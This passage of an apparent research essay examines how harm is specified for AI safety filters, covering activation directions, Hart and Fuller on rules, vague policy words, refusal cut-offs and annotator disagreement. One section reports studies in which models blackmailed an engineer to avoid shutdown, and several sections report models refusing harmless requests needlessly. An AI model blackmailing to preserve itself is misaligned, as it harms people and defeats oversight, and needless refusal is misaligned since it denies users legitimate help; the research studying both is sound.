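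These successes don't require a single true harm direction. In four chat models, Llorente-Saguer compared a direction based on the largest value of each activation number across the prompt with one based on activations just before the reply. They were 73° apart on average, a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Yet each still separated the test prompts with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 when applied to activations recorded the other way. Evidently, many quite different directions can separate the same prompts. The choice of direction matters little for a filter if the prompts it screens resemble the test prompts, but it matters more for steering, because moving a model along a direction also changes whatever else varies along it.

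A filter with a high AUC can also miss most harmful prompts. With the cut-off set so that 1% of harmless prompts triggered a false alarm, a safety classifier with nine billion parameters and an AUC of 0.94 caught only 30% of the harmful ones, while Llorente-Saguer's difference of means caught 71%. He tested only single, cleanly written English prompts, so his results don't conflict with the much lower AUCs that Mishra and colleagues found after rewording.

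The case for a single direction is therefore strongest when users ask for things plainly and the developer has enough varied examples. With 2,000 examples of each kind, Mishra and colleagues' linear probe beat the classifier using sentence embeddings on persuasive requests in all 15 models, by about 0.11 AUC. It also learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones that contain alarming words much better than the text classifiers did. But with the cut-off set for those alarmingly worded prompts, the probe flagged 59% of the harmless requests written in the style of an attack, while the models themselves had refused only 4%.

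## Do written definitions and examples specify harm better than a name?

A direction computed from harmful and harmless prompts can reflect phrasing or punctuation that nobody meant to include. A written definition avoids that mistake because the developer states what should count as harmful. But a person or model still has to apply the definition to particular cases, and lawyers have long argued about how far the wording of a definition can settle such cases in advance.

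### Open texture and the park

In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann described what he called the open texture of ordinary words. A definition may settle every case its author thought of and still give no answer about one that nobody foresaw. Waismann imagined a creature that looked like a cat but grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. People use the word "cat" without difficulty, but their usage doesn't decide whether this creature is one. He distinguished open texture from vagueness. A more exact rule can make a vague word precise, for instance by setting a minimum height for "tall", but no rule can anticipate every case.

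Harmful content fairly often takes new forms that a written definition doesn't cover. Suppose a website banned posting intimate photographs without the subject's consent. Image generators can now make intimate pictures of real people. Most people would probably want the ban to cover these pictures, although they aren't photographs.

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart made a related point about law with his best-known example, a fictional rule that bans vehicles from a park, which he used in a 1958 debate with Lon Fuller. Schauer (2008) explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Hart held that rules have a core of clear applications and a penumbra of uncertain ones. A car is in the core, but bicycles, roller skates and toy cars are in the penumbra, where the word "vehicle" alone doesn't settle whether the rule applies.

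Fuller replied with a counterexample that seems to fall within the core. Some residents want to mount a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is in perfect working order, so it seems clearly to be a vehicle, but Fuller thought the rule obviously didn't forbid the memorial. He concluded that nobody can apply a rule, even to an apparently easy case, without considering its purpose.

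If Hart is right, a developer's definition can handle the clear cases, and the developer only needs to worry about borderline ones. On Fuller's view, a definition without a purpose can fail even in clear cases. A sword is clearly a weapon, for example, but a ban on pictures of weapons would wrongly block a picture of one in a museum case.

### Definitions reach too far and usage falls short

Judges who want the ordinary meaning of a word often look it up in a dictionary, and some now search large collections of text to see how people use it. Tobia (2020), in *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, asked whether people using either source apply a word to the same things they would without it.

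The first experiment divided 206 people into three groups. One group said whether each of ten things, such as a car or a bicycle, was a vehicle. The second group judged whether things were an "ailac", an invented word given a dictionary definition of "vehicle", so that they couldn't rely on what they knew about vehicles. The definition was "a means of carrying or transporting something", or an agent of transmission. The third group also judged ailacs, but from examples of usage, which were the words that most often appear near "vehicle" in news articles, such as "electric", "motor" and "parking", and some extracts from the articles.

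The definition worked fairly well on these ten things, but the examples of usage did not. People who relied on the examples mostly left out bicycles, airplanes and golf carts, and only about half counted a bus.

A later experiment used 25 things, some of which Tobia chose because a broad definition might wrongly include them. The participants were 96 American judges, 232 law students and 201 members of the public. Most of the judges who had only the definition counted a baby carrier worn on the shoulders as an ailac. Nearly every judge with the definition also included canoes, bicycles and airplanes, while nearly every judge with the examples left them out. The law students and the public answered much as the judges did.

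Typicality helps to explain the pattern. Another 82 people rated how far they agreed that each of the original ten things was a "prototypical" vehicle, and how far it was "technically" one. Answers based on usage correlated with the "prototypical" ratings at 0.93, and answers based on the definition correlated with the "technically" ratings at 0.95. Ten items are few for a correlation, but the explanation makes sense. Writers mostly use "vehicle" for cars, so the extracts showed readers typical examples. The definition had to be broad enough to include canoes, so it also included baby carriers.

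Tobia also calculated how often each source would lead someone to the wrong answer. By one standard, the right answer is "vehicle" if at least half of people call the thing a vehicle. Every judge called a bus a vehicle, but only 68% of those who relied on usage did, so the error for buses is 32%. The error rate is the average over all the items. Stricter standards require 75% or 90% of people to agree.

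The last experiment extended this to ten words, including "weapon", "food" and "furniture", with 25 items for each and 2,835 participants. It also compared bare definitions with the dictionary's full entries, some of which added examples.

| Information about the invented word | Error if half must agree | Error if 75% must agree | Error if 90% must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of usage | 41.9% | 39.1% | 39.5% |
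| Definition only | 35.1% | 46.9% | 47.6% |
| Definition with the dictionary's examples | 34.2% | 36.4% | 41.3% |

These results are poor, since random answers would have an error rate of 50%. The definition alone did worse under the stricter standards because fewer things counted as members, so more of the things it included were mistakes. Adding examples helped most at the 75% standard, where it cut the error rate by about ten percentage points, even though some entries had no examples.

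Part of the error comes from requiring a yes or no where people are divided. They split about evenly, for example, on whether a canoe is a vehicle. Tobia therefore also compared the percentage of people in each group who said yes. The average difference from ordinary judgment was 25.1 percentage points for usage, 20.8 for the bare definition and 18.4 for the definition with examples. The definition with examples had also done best at the 50% and 75% standards, though usage did slightly better at the 90% standard.

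These figures exaggerate the problem for familiar words. Tobia says the error rates apply to someone who relies on the definition or the usage data alone, but a reviewer who reads a policy on violence already knows roughly what violence is, and a language model has also learned roughly what the word means. The rates are probably more accurate for categories that a company has invented, such as "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", where the reader has little information except the policy.

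The experiments also put examples at an unnecessary disadvantage, because nobody chose the extracts to teach the boundary of the category. OpenAI's guide to writing policies recommends examples near the boundary, which a sample of ordinary usage will mostly lack. So the evidence counts against collecting the most common examples, but it doesn't show that well-chosen examples fail.

### What a rule says and what it is for

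Hart and Fuller disagree partly about how people apply rules, and a series of experiments with mostly Brazilian volunteers has tested this. Suppose a homeowner bans shoes in the house to keep the floor clean. A guest in brand-new shoes breaks the wording of the rule but leaves the floor clean, while a guest with muddy bare feet follows the wording but dirties the floor. Given the rule's purpose, its wording covers too much in the first case and too little in the second.

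In one experiment, 200 volunteers judged cases like these for four rules, including the ban on vehicles in the park. They had an estimated 62% chance of saying someone had broken the rule when the person violated only its wording, and a 22% chance when the person defeated only its purpose. People with legal training showed the same pattern. Wording therefore mattered more than purpose, as Hart would expect, but it didn't settle the question, because then the figures would have been close to 100% and 0%.

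A more familiar case is a restaurant that bans dogs because one had annoyed its customers. Of the volunteers who considered it, 97% said that a customer with a badly behaved dog broke the rule, 48% said so about a customer with a guide dog, and 7% about a customer with a goldfish. Everyone could agree that a guide dog is a dog, so vagueness in the word "dog" can't explain the disagreement over guide dogs.

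Purpose seems to matter more when the wording is unclear. Another experiment used 24 borderline cases, such as a driver who dictates messages to his phone under a law against sending text messages while driving. One group judged whether the person had broken the rule, a second whether the person had done what the wording described, and a third whether the person was morally to blame. Across the cases, judgments about rule-breaking correlated at 0.55 with judgments about wording and at 0.61 with judgments about blame. Hart could accept this result, since he never claimed that wording decides borderline cases.

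The last experiment in the series is the most useful for anyone who collects labels from people. Its 364 volunteers rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that someone had broken a rule. Some also had to say whether the person was morally to blame.

| | Only the wording broken | Only the purpose defeated |
|---|---|---|
| No question about blame | 3.46 | 3.54 |
| With a question about blame | 4.58 | 3.45 |

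People applied the wording more strictly when they were asked the extra question, and otherwise treated the two kinds of case alike. The researchers suggest that people who can give their moral view separately no longer feel a need to express it in their verdict on the rule. If content reviewers behave the same way, a reviewer who is asked only "Does this post break the policy?" will mix in a view about whether the post is harmful. Asking separately whether the post is harmful might give the developer cleaner labels for both questions. This is a guess, since the experiments concerned shoes, dogs and telephones, and the highest average in the table is only slightly above the middle of the scale.

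Hampton and colleagues found that stating a purpose did not make people agree more about borderline furniture or fruit. This can be consistent with the results above, because a purpose helps only if it bears on the disputed cases. Knowing that a rule exists to keep the floor clean helps people decide about muddy feet, but knowing that a tax office wants a list of furniture doesn't help them decide about bookends. A developer who includes a purpose in a policy should therefore choose one that helps settle the disputed cases.

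### Rules for models

AI companies now write long documents of this kind for their models. Anthropic's constitution sets out how its Claude models should act and why, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec for its own models. Both combine rules, reasons and worked cases. The Model Spec includes many sample requests with better and worse replies, while Anthropic's constitution gives more of its length to explanation and reserves absolute prohibitions for a short list of extreme harms. In Hart's and Fuller's terms, the constitution relies mainly on purpose, except in that short list, which relies on wording.

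There is a good case for using some of each. If everyone follows a rule's wording, people can predict how it will apply, and those who disagree about values can still coordinate around it. Following the wording also takes less effort than working out the best answer in each case, and it leaves less room for biased or mistaken reasoning. These advantages matter most where a single error would be very harmful. They matter less for an ordinary request near the edge of a category, where a literal reading is more likely to give the wrong answer.

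Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, separate models that screen what users ask and what Claude answers, instead learn from examples generated from a written specification. The developer lists allowed and forbidden kinds of content, which might permit recipes for mustard and prohibit recipes for mustard gas, and a language model writes many examples of each kind. The allowed examples, like the matched harmless prompts in the previous section, keep the classifier from learning that anything involving mustard or chemistry is dangerous.

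This method turns a definition into examples, so it can go wrong in both ways Tobia found. If the definition is too broad, the examples will be too. And if the model that writes the examples produces mostly typical cases, the classifier may get few unusual ones, even if the developer worded the definition carefully.

The share of harmless requests that such a classifier blocks can also be misleading. Suppose one harmless request in a thousand is close to something on the forbidden list, and the classifier blocks 30% of those and no other harmless requests. It then blocks only 0.03% of harmless requests overall, but a chemistry teacher who mostly asks questions of that kind would have about 30% of those questions blocked.

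### One word, several readings

Whoever applies a written policy has to decide what its words mean. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, distinguish two difficulties in doing so. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, among other things. It is also vague because, even if it is taken to mean emotional harm, it may be unclear whether a particular insult is bad enough to count.

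Models are good at identifying what a word means in a sentence when they have a list of meanings to choose from. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) had models choose from the entries in WordNet, a large dictionary database. The best model was right 95.6% of the time, and the leading models' scores were too close to rank them.

The remaining errors turned out to be partly a problem with the dictionary. Three professional lexicographers reviewed the items on which the models' answers looked suspicious, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.537. Kappa is

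(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance),

so 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If two reviewers would agree 35% of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.537 means that they actually agreed about 70% of the time. When Philippov and colleagues merged closely related meanings, the experts agreed more often with each other and the models' accuracy rose as well. The same may be true of policies. A company that divides harassment into a dozen subtypes, each with its own definition, may be drawing distinctions that its own experts can't apply consistently.

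Gur-Arieh and colleagues are more worried about terms that have several legitimate readings and no single correct one. They call it "ambiguity collapse" when a model is given such a term and returns one answer as if the matter were settled. In 2023 a law required an Iowa school district to remove library books that depicted "sex acts", and the district used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue instead of reviewing each book. Librarians who disagreed about a novel would have had to argue about what the law meant, but ChatGPT gave an answer without that argument.

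Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that people and institutions also often settle on one reading, but they give three reasons to think models are different. The same model answers an enormous number of questions, so any tendency it has spreads widely. Users may take its confident prose as final, where they would treat a colleague's opinion as something to think about. And a court or medical body, unlike a model, usually has to give its reasons and can face an appeal.

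The most serious risk on their list for a content filter is the loss of borderline cases. A filter that has to label everything "safe" or "harmful" leaves no record of which cases were unclear. If another developer later trains a model on those labels, the first model's reading becomes the standard. They also cite evidence that different models apply incompatible definitions of hate speech when moderating, so a company that changes its supplier might change its policy without editing the text.

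The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often any of this happens. It also accepts that models often have to choose one interpretation to be useful. A filter has to block a post or let it through, but it could still record that the case was close, and OpenAI's advice to send ambiguous cases to a person depends on the model detecting them.

Vagueness is the harder problem for written policies, because they rely so much on words of degree, such as "graphic", "severe" and "mild". *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (Tabach, 2026) tested ten such words on one model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The model had to set a percentage in response to instructions like "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation", in which only the word of degree changed.

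The ten words produced only five typical answers. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50%. The five strongest words gave between 60% and 70%, with "drastically" and "dramatically" at the top. "Moderately" gave 45%, below the weaker words, possibly because the model treated it as an instruction to keep things moderate. The answers broadly followed the intended strength of the words, with a correlation of 0.845. But a policy that allowed "mildly" graphic pictures and blocked "moderately" graphic ones would depend on the kind of distinction that the model reversed.

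The effect of a word also depended on the starting percentage. Tabach told the model the current percentage and asked for an increase. Starting from 0% or 5%, strong words led to answers about 40 percentage points higher than weak words did. Starting from 75%, all ten words led to 80%. This is partly reasonable because there is less room to increase near the top, but a person who asked for a drastic increase might have expected more than five points. Starting from 89%, the model made no change in 121 of 300 runs. Some of the stronger words led to no change, while the weaker words still produced small increases.

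Tabach tested no people, so nobody knows how far these answers differ from human ones. People, too, might treat "slightly" and "marginally" as the same. The order of the ten words was Tabach's own, and estimating a percentage of working time is different from judging violence. The experiment mainly gives developers a reason to test the words of degree in their own policies, such as by swapping "mild" for "moderate" and checking whether the verdicts change in the right direction.

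### Giving reasons

A stated reason can extend a rule to cases that its wording and examples miss. The wording of the ban on intimate photographs doesn't cover a generated picture, and examples showing only real photographs wouldn't either. But if the policy explains that the ban exists to protect people from sexual exposure they didn't agree to, a reader can see that it covers the generated picture too. A reason can also limit a rule. The memorial truck can stay in the park because it endangers nobody.

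A drawback of giving reasons is that the reader must judge how well each case fits them. Two reviewers who both want to protect people from exposure could still disagree about a satirical cartoon of a naked politician. A reader who knows a rule and its purpose may also be swayed by a superficial resemblance to an earlier case, as Allen and Brooks found in experiments with imaginary animals.

The best evidence on giving reasons in training comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Earlier research at Anthropic, where they work, had shown that models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. The researchers compared several ways of teaching models something like the category of unethical means to an end.

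Kutasov and colleagues generated scenarios much like those in three tests of misbehaviour and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did nothing wrong. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these examples lowered its average rate of misbehaviour on the tests only from 22% to 15%. They then produced new transcripts by instructing the model to think about its ethics and values in its answers, and removed the instruction before training. In these transcripts, the assistant still acted correctly but also explained its actions. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3%, and training on a larger set of the same kind lowered it to about 1%.

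Next they tried examples that were much less like the tests. In these, the user, not the assistant, faced an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gave advice. This set lowered misbehaviour as much as the larger one, which was 28 times its size.

The more important difference appeared in a broader automated audit, where training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour and the model trained on advice did best of those compared. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included test-like scenarios, shows a similar pattern. Its rate of blackmail was close to zero, but in situations far from those scenarios it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

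The comparison doesn't cleanly show that reasons teach a category and examples don't, because the advice was itself a set of examples, and it differed from the other sets in its situations and in the care that went into it. As a final step, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than the original 22%, although the first drafts also came from a model instructed to follow the constitution. The improvement evidently depended on the quality of the reasoning and not merely on its presence. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

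They also trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories in which AI systems behave well. None of this material was about the test scenarios. In one experiment, the training reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. This is the closest available test of teaching a category by description, and it worked reasonably well, though 19% is still high. When they rewrote the documents as questions and answers, models remembered the constitution less accurately.

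These experiments measured how models behave, not where they draw a boundary. One model that chose blackmail wrote that using personal information as leverage "could be considered blackmail", but went ahead because it thought the stakes were high. A better definition of blackmail would not have stopped it. Kutasov and colleagues think the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations. In an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what it had learned from stories about AI. Consistent with this, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

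The results support giving reasons, but they come from a few older models and one company's methods. In December, seven months after those results, Lindsey (2026) was more cautious in the same company's *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general assessment, not a new experiment, but it comes from researchers who investigate such failures.

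For a developer with a written policy, the choice of test cases matters as much as the wording. If a policy on threats gives examples with guns and knives, the developer needs to test it on other kinds of threats, such as a man threatening someone with a bat.

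## How much of the error could a better boundary remove?

Developers can move a specification's boundary closer to the one people would draw by improving its definitions, using several prototypes instead of one name, and adding harmless examples that closely match the harmful ones. Some errors would remain even with the best possible boundary. The input may lack the facts that decide the case, such as who is asking, why, and what will happen next. People who know all the facts may still disagree.

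A better specification of the same input can correct some of a chatbot filter's errors but not others. It can correct a filter that blocks a question about killing a frozen computer program, because any reader can see that the question is harmless. It can't settle whether to allow a request for help setting up an Instagram account in the style of a famous singer, because a marketing student and a scammer might use exactly the same words. It also can't settle whether to allow a request for a satirical cartoon of a naked politician, because people may disagree about that even when they know who wants it and why.

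### Where to put the cut-off

A filter that gives each case a probability p of being harmful still needs a cut-off. Let M be the cost of a miss and O the cost of overreach. Allowing the case has an expected cost of p × M, and suppressing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × O. Suppression is therefore cheaper when

p × M > (1 − p) × O, which is the same as p > O ÷ (M + O).

If a miss is nine times as bad as overreach, the cut-off is 1 ÷ (9 + 1) = 0.1. Suppose a hundred requests each have a probability p of 0.3 of being harmful. The filter refuses them all, although 70 of them are harmless. This is the right decision by the developer's weighting, because refusing them all gives a loss of 70 units, while answering them all would give a loss of 30 × 9 = 270.

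The next table applies three cut-offs to 400 requests, 100 each at p = 0.05, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.95.

| Cut-off | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests refused | Total cost if a miss counts nine times as much | Total cost if both count the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 115 | 160 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 45 | 360 | 80 |
| 0.8 | 95 | 5 | 860 | 100 |

Raising the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.5 avoids 70 needless refusals but lets through 30 more harmful requests. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of error is, and no cut-off eliminates both.

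The calculation assumes that the probabilities are right. If a filter gives the question about the frozen program a probability of 0.8, better examples or a better definition could lower that number and remove the refusal without causing any new misses. But if 0.3 is the correct probability given everything in the text, rewriting the definition can't reduce the uncertainty.

Developers don't always choose these costs deliberately. In the *SafetyAnalyst* paper, Li and colleagues have a language model list everyone an answer might affect and the possible harms and benefits to each. A formula with 28 adjustable weights then combines the list into one score. After the researchers fitted the weights to 500 labelled prompts, a benefit counted for only 7.59% as much as a harm. Treated as a ratio of costs, that would put the cut-off at about 0.07. But nobody decided that a harm should matter 13 times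 as much as a benefit, because the weights were chosen to best reproduce the labels. The fitted formula also gave almost no weight to unlikely effects, whereas in the calculation above a small chance of a terrible outcome can justify a refusal.

### Facts that aren't in the request

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found in *CASE-Bench* that context had a large and statistically significant effect on whether people considered a query safe to answer. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, the test pairs each of 450 queries with one safe and one unsafe context, and about 21 people judged each pairing. Language models often disagreed with people's judgments. Commercial models did so especially in the safe contexts, which suggests they were too cautious. Harm also depends on context for physical systems. *Science of Safe AI*, a 2025 workshop report, gives the example of a robot that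 spills water, which is less harmful in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance.

Suppose 100 people send the request about the singer's Instagram account, and 30 of them plan to scam her fans. Since p is 0.3 and the cut-off is 0.1, the filter refuses everyone. The chatbot could instead ask what the account is for. Suppose 63 of the 70 harmless users answer convincingly and the other seven give up, while three of the 30 scammers invent a convincing story. Among the 66 people who gave convincing answers, p is now 3/66, or about 0.05, so the chatbot can help them. Among the other 34, p is about 0.79, so it refuses. Needless refusals fall from 70 to 7, but the chatbot now helps three scammers. If each of these misses counts as much as nine needless refusals, the weighted error falls from 70 to 7 + 27 = 34.

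The benefit depends on how many scammers lie well. If more than seven of them invent a convincing story, p for the convincing group rises above 0.1, and the chatbot should refuse everyone again. Lying in a chat takes almost no effort, so a developer can't assume the number will stay low.

Account information, such as a verified employer or a confirmed age, is harder to fake than a sentence typed by the user, so it could lower p more reliably. It can also reveal that an ordinary answer would be harmful. Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues point out that the harm from advice on health or finance depends on the person's circumstances, so a diet plan that suits most people could be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. However, users give up some privacy, and honest people without the right credentials still get refusals.

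A partial answer can reduce the total loss without giving the chatbot any new facts. The chatbot could explain what makes the singer's style distinctive and how to label a parody account, but leave out anything that would help the account pass as hers. Suppose this gives harmless users 60% of what they wanted and lets scammers do only 5% of the damage. The total loss is then 70 × 0.4 + 30 × 0.05 × 9 = 41.5, much lower than the loss from refusing everyone, and this approach doesn't depend on users telling the truth. The annotation form for *FalseReject* (2025), a resource for reducing needless refusals, includes a question about whether this kind of answer would be better than a flat refusal. For some requests, such as one for a stranger's home address, a helpful partial answer isn't possible because the useful part and the harmful part are the same.

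The singer example comes from *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well 14 models respond to clarification. It simulated 5,970 conversations based on 398 requests that look harmful but have a harmless purpose. Each request had a checklist of about 18 pieces of harmless information the user needed. The models' first replies supplied between 10.5% and 37.6% of this information. When the user explained the purpose, the range was 37.0% to 75.2% by the end of the conversation. Without an explanation it was 15.3% to 49.6%, so part of the gain came from talking for longer.

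When users explained their purpose, the model's next reply covered 16.4 percentage points more of the checklist than its average reply, but when they only complained about the refusal, it covered 7.1 points less.

The extra help came with more harmful content. The share of conversations in which an automatic judge found at least one harmful reply rose for every model, from 7.9% to 12.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 9.4% to 65.0% for Qwen3-Next-80B. Some of this rise is due to length, since longer conversations give a model more chances to produce a harmful reply. But the difference between models suggests that developers can make a model responsive to explanations without making it nearly as permissive as Qwen3-Next-80B.

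All of the simulated users were honest, however, so the study doesn't show how many scammers would succeed with the same explanations. Whether a clarifying question is worth asking depends on that number.

### How close can a model get to people's ratings?

In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the same 150 mostly borderline prompts, which allows a rough estimate of how much error comes from the boundary and how much from disagreement. Li and colleagues used 100 of the prompts to adjust models and the other 50 to test them. They measured the average gap between a model's prediction and each person's rating, shown here in points on the 100-point scale. WildGuard is a model trained to classify prompts as safe or harmful.

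| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| WildGuard, yes or no | 40.3 |
| Random guesses | 38.6 |
| WildGuard, probability of harm | 36.4 |
| SafetyAnalyst, fitted to average ratings | 36.1 |
| SafetyAnalyst, fitted to each person's ratings | 31.1 |
| GPT-4.1, no examples | 26.3 |
| GPT-4.1, shown 100 average ratings | 25.4 |
| GPT-4.1, shown 100 of the person's own ratings | 19.6 |

WildGuard's yes-or-no answers were worse than random guesses, mainly because a prediction of 0 or 100 is far from any rating in the middle. Using its probabilities instead reduced the error by about four points. The filter may still be useful for blatant requests, which the test mostly leaves out.

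Even without seeing any ratings, GPT-4.1 did much better than the specialized safety models, so those models' boundaries could be improved. Showing GPT-4.1 the average ratings reduced its error by less than one point. Other general models that saw the average ratings, including the newer GPT-5 and several versions of Claude, had errors between 25.0 and 27.3.

There is reason to expect a limit, because a model that knows only the text has to make the same prediction for every rater. If five people rate a prompt 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, the best single prediction is 50, and its average error is (40 + 20 + 0 + 20 + 40) ÷ 5 = 24 points. No definition, direction or list of examples can improve on that without information about the rater. The similar results from so many models suggest that this limit for PluriHarms may not be far below 25 points. Li and colleagues could check by calculating the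 error of the best single prediction for each prompt.

Giving GPT-4.1 a person's own ratings as examples reduced its error by about another six points, from 25.4 to 19.6. GPT-5's error with such examples was 19.5. When GPT-4.1 instead used a written summary of the person's values that it had inferred from the same ratings, its error was 23.3. Like written policies, the summary left out some of what the examples contained.

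On this test, a better reading of the same text cut the error from about 36 points to 25, and information about the individual cut it to just under 20. These proportions would be different for ordinary requests, where people disagree less. The test also measured distances on a scale rather than misses and overreach. A prediction of 45 for a rating of 55 is a small error here, but it would be a miss for a filter with a cut-off at 50.

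Few users would rate 100 prompts to set up a filter. The session, which included questionnaires and all 150 prompts, typically took 65 minutes. Fewer ratings may be enough if the developer chooses them well. Using 10 or 20 of a person's ratings as examples, Li and colleagues got better predictions when the rated prompts were similar to the new one than when they were chosen at random.

### Disagreeing with oneself

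Some of the remaining error comes from people's own inconsistency. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, but a few prompts are close in meaning. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found seven such pairs and considered three of them equivalent. On those three, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing its automatic shutdown. The researchers treat these requests as identical, though "maximize reactor power output" may have sounded like a legitimate goal. It is harder to find such a reason in another dataset, where one person rated the same exchange of greetings, beginning with "Hello", as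 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

Across all seven pairs, a person's two scores differed by 16.3 points on average. Four of the pairs differed in meaning, so this gap doesn't directly measure inconsistency. But it is close to the 19.5-point error of the best personalized predictions. Since a model can't reliably predict a rating that the person wouldn't reliably repeat, those predictions may have less room to improve than they seem to.

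Leaving out the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points higher than the other half. Part of this difference may arise because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A developer who treated the higher ratings as the correct ones could therefore be mistaken.

Hiring experts doesn't necessarily produce agreement either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), board-certified psychiatrists did not reliably agree on whether chatbots' replies about mental health were therapeutically appropriate. The paper attributes this to different professional views of what a good reply should do.

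### Learning from the whole spread of votes

Most datasets have three to five raters per item and keep only the majority label. If 40% of people would call a conversation unsafe, a majority of three randomly chosen raters will call it unsafe about 35% of the time. The final label then depends heavily on which raters were assigned to it.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem. In one part of the dataset, 123 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations between people and a chatbot. After the researchers removed 19 careless raters, each conversation still had 104 ratings, enough that a view held by 40% of people would get most of the ratings less than 2% of the time. The dataset also records each rater's age group, gender and ethnicity, so a developer can see who disagreed as well as how many.

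A year earlier, *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) had proposed a way to use such information. Its model predicts how each rater would label a new comment. The developer specifies a jury, for example six men and six women from several ethnic groups, and the program repeatedly draws raters who fit that description, predicts their votes and combines the results. When 18 moderators of online communities designed juries for toxic comments, the verdict changed on 14% of the comments. The juries included 2.9 times as many non-white members as the original dataset effectively had. The method makes the developer choose openly whose judgment should count, though it doesn't resolve the disagreement. The 2026 paper *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* applies a similar idea to whole groups, with a separate harm label for each of four cultural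 groups.

Some apparent disagreement turns out to be a problem with the instructions. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, returned to the 350 DICES conversations. They listed the concepts present in each one, such as a false claim or a change of subject, and fitted a short set of rules to each rater's labels. Comparing those rules with rules fitted to expert labels revealed two causes of disagreement, and comparing rules fitted to the majority labels of different demographic groups revealed a third:

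- Some raters had misunderstood the task. They marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, when they were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply.
- Others had to fill a gap in the policy, which didn't settle whether changing the subject was an adequate response to a harmful remark.
- Groups also had different standards. When a user argued that the Earth is flat and the chatbot responded kindly before moving on to Mount Everest, millennials tended to call the reply unsafe and older raters tended to accept it.

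Clearer instructions would help with the misunderstanding, and a more complete policy would help with changes of subject. Both are improvements to the specification, so a split vote doesn't necessarily reflect a conflict of values. The paper doesn't estimate how much of the disagreement each cause explains. Its rules also only approximate how people decide, and with 350 conversations, some of the rules may fit by chance.

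Keeping every rater's label, not just the majority label, doesn't make contested cases easy to classify. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) used social media posts that three people had each labelled hateful, offensive or normal. They trained one classifier on the majority label, one on the proportion of votes for each label, and one with a separate output for each of 106 raters, and averaged the outputs of the third. All three classifiers were right about 80% of the time or slightly more when the raters had agreed, but 58%, 58% and 55% of the time, respectively, when the raters had disagreed.

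That comparison is somewhat unfair to the methods that keep the votes, because "right" seems to mean matching the majority. A classifier that accurately reflected a two-to-one split would get no credit for including the third vote. Keeping the votes did lower confidence in wrong answers. On posts split between hateful and offensive, the classifier trained on majority labels was on average 71% confident in its wrong answers, compared with 50% for the one with separate outputs. This helps a developer who uses a confidence cut-off, because the filter can send low-confidence posts to a person.

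Muhumuza and colleagues also suggest replacing the labels with a graded scale, such as 1 to 5, and predict that raters would then disagree less at the boundary. A scale would at least record mild differences as mild. But the raters in PluriHarms used a 100-point scale and still disagreed widely.

### When somebody else bears the harm

If personal ratings predict people's judgments best, giving each user a personal boundary works well when that user is the one affected. Someone who enjoys gory horror stories can allow more blood than someone who finds it distressing, and neither choice hurts anyone else.

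The argument fails for a request such as instructions for fraud, because the victim bears the loss from a miss and the user bears the loss from a refusal. If users counted only their own losses, a fraudster would set the loss from a miss at zero. The cut-off would then be O ÷ (0 + O) = 1, and the filter would never refuse. Even if the fraudster's harm ratings were sincere and a model predicted them perfectly, the fraud would harm the victim just as much.

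*Personalisation within bounds* (2023) proposes three layers of control over personalized language models. National or international rules set limits that nobody can change, the provider may add its own, and users adjust the model within those limits. The paper also warns that models that adapt to each user could harm society as a whole by deepening divisions, as personalized news and social media feeds have done. Self-harm is hard to place in this scheme. The user is the one who gets hurt, but a person in crisis might choose a setting that they would reject a week later.

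When others bear the harm, people need a shared boundary, and they will disagree about where it should be. Gordon and colleagues suggest giving more jury seats to the people most often targeted, such as women and Black people for online harassment. Those people would have to read a lot of abuse aimed at their own groups. Muhumuza and colleagues, who also want targeted communities to label such posts, would require fair pay, clear warnings, voluntary participation and mental-health support.
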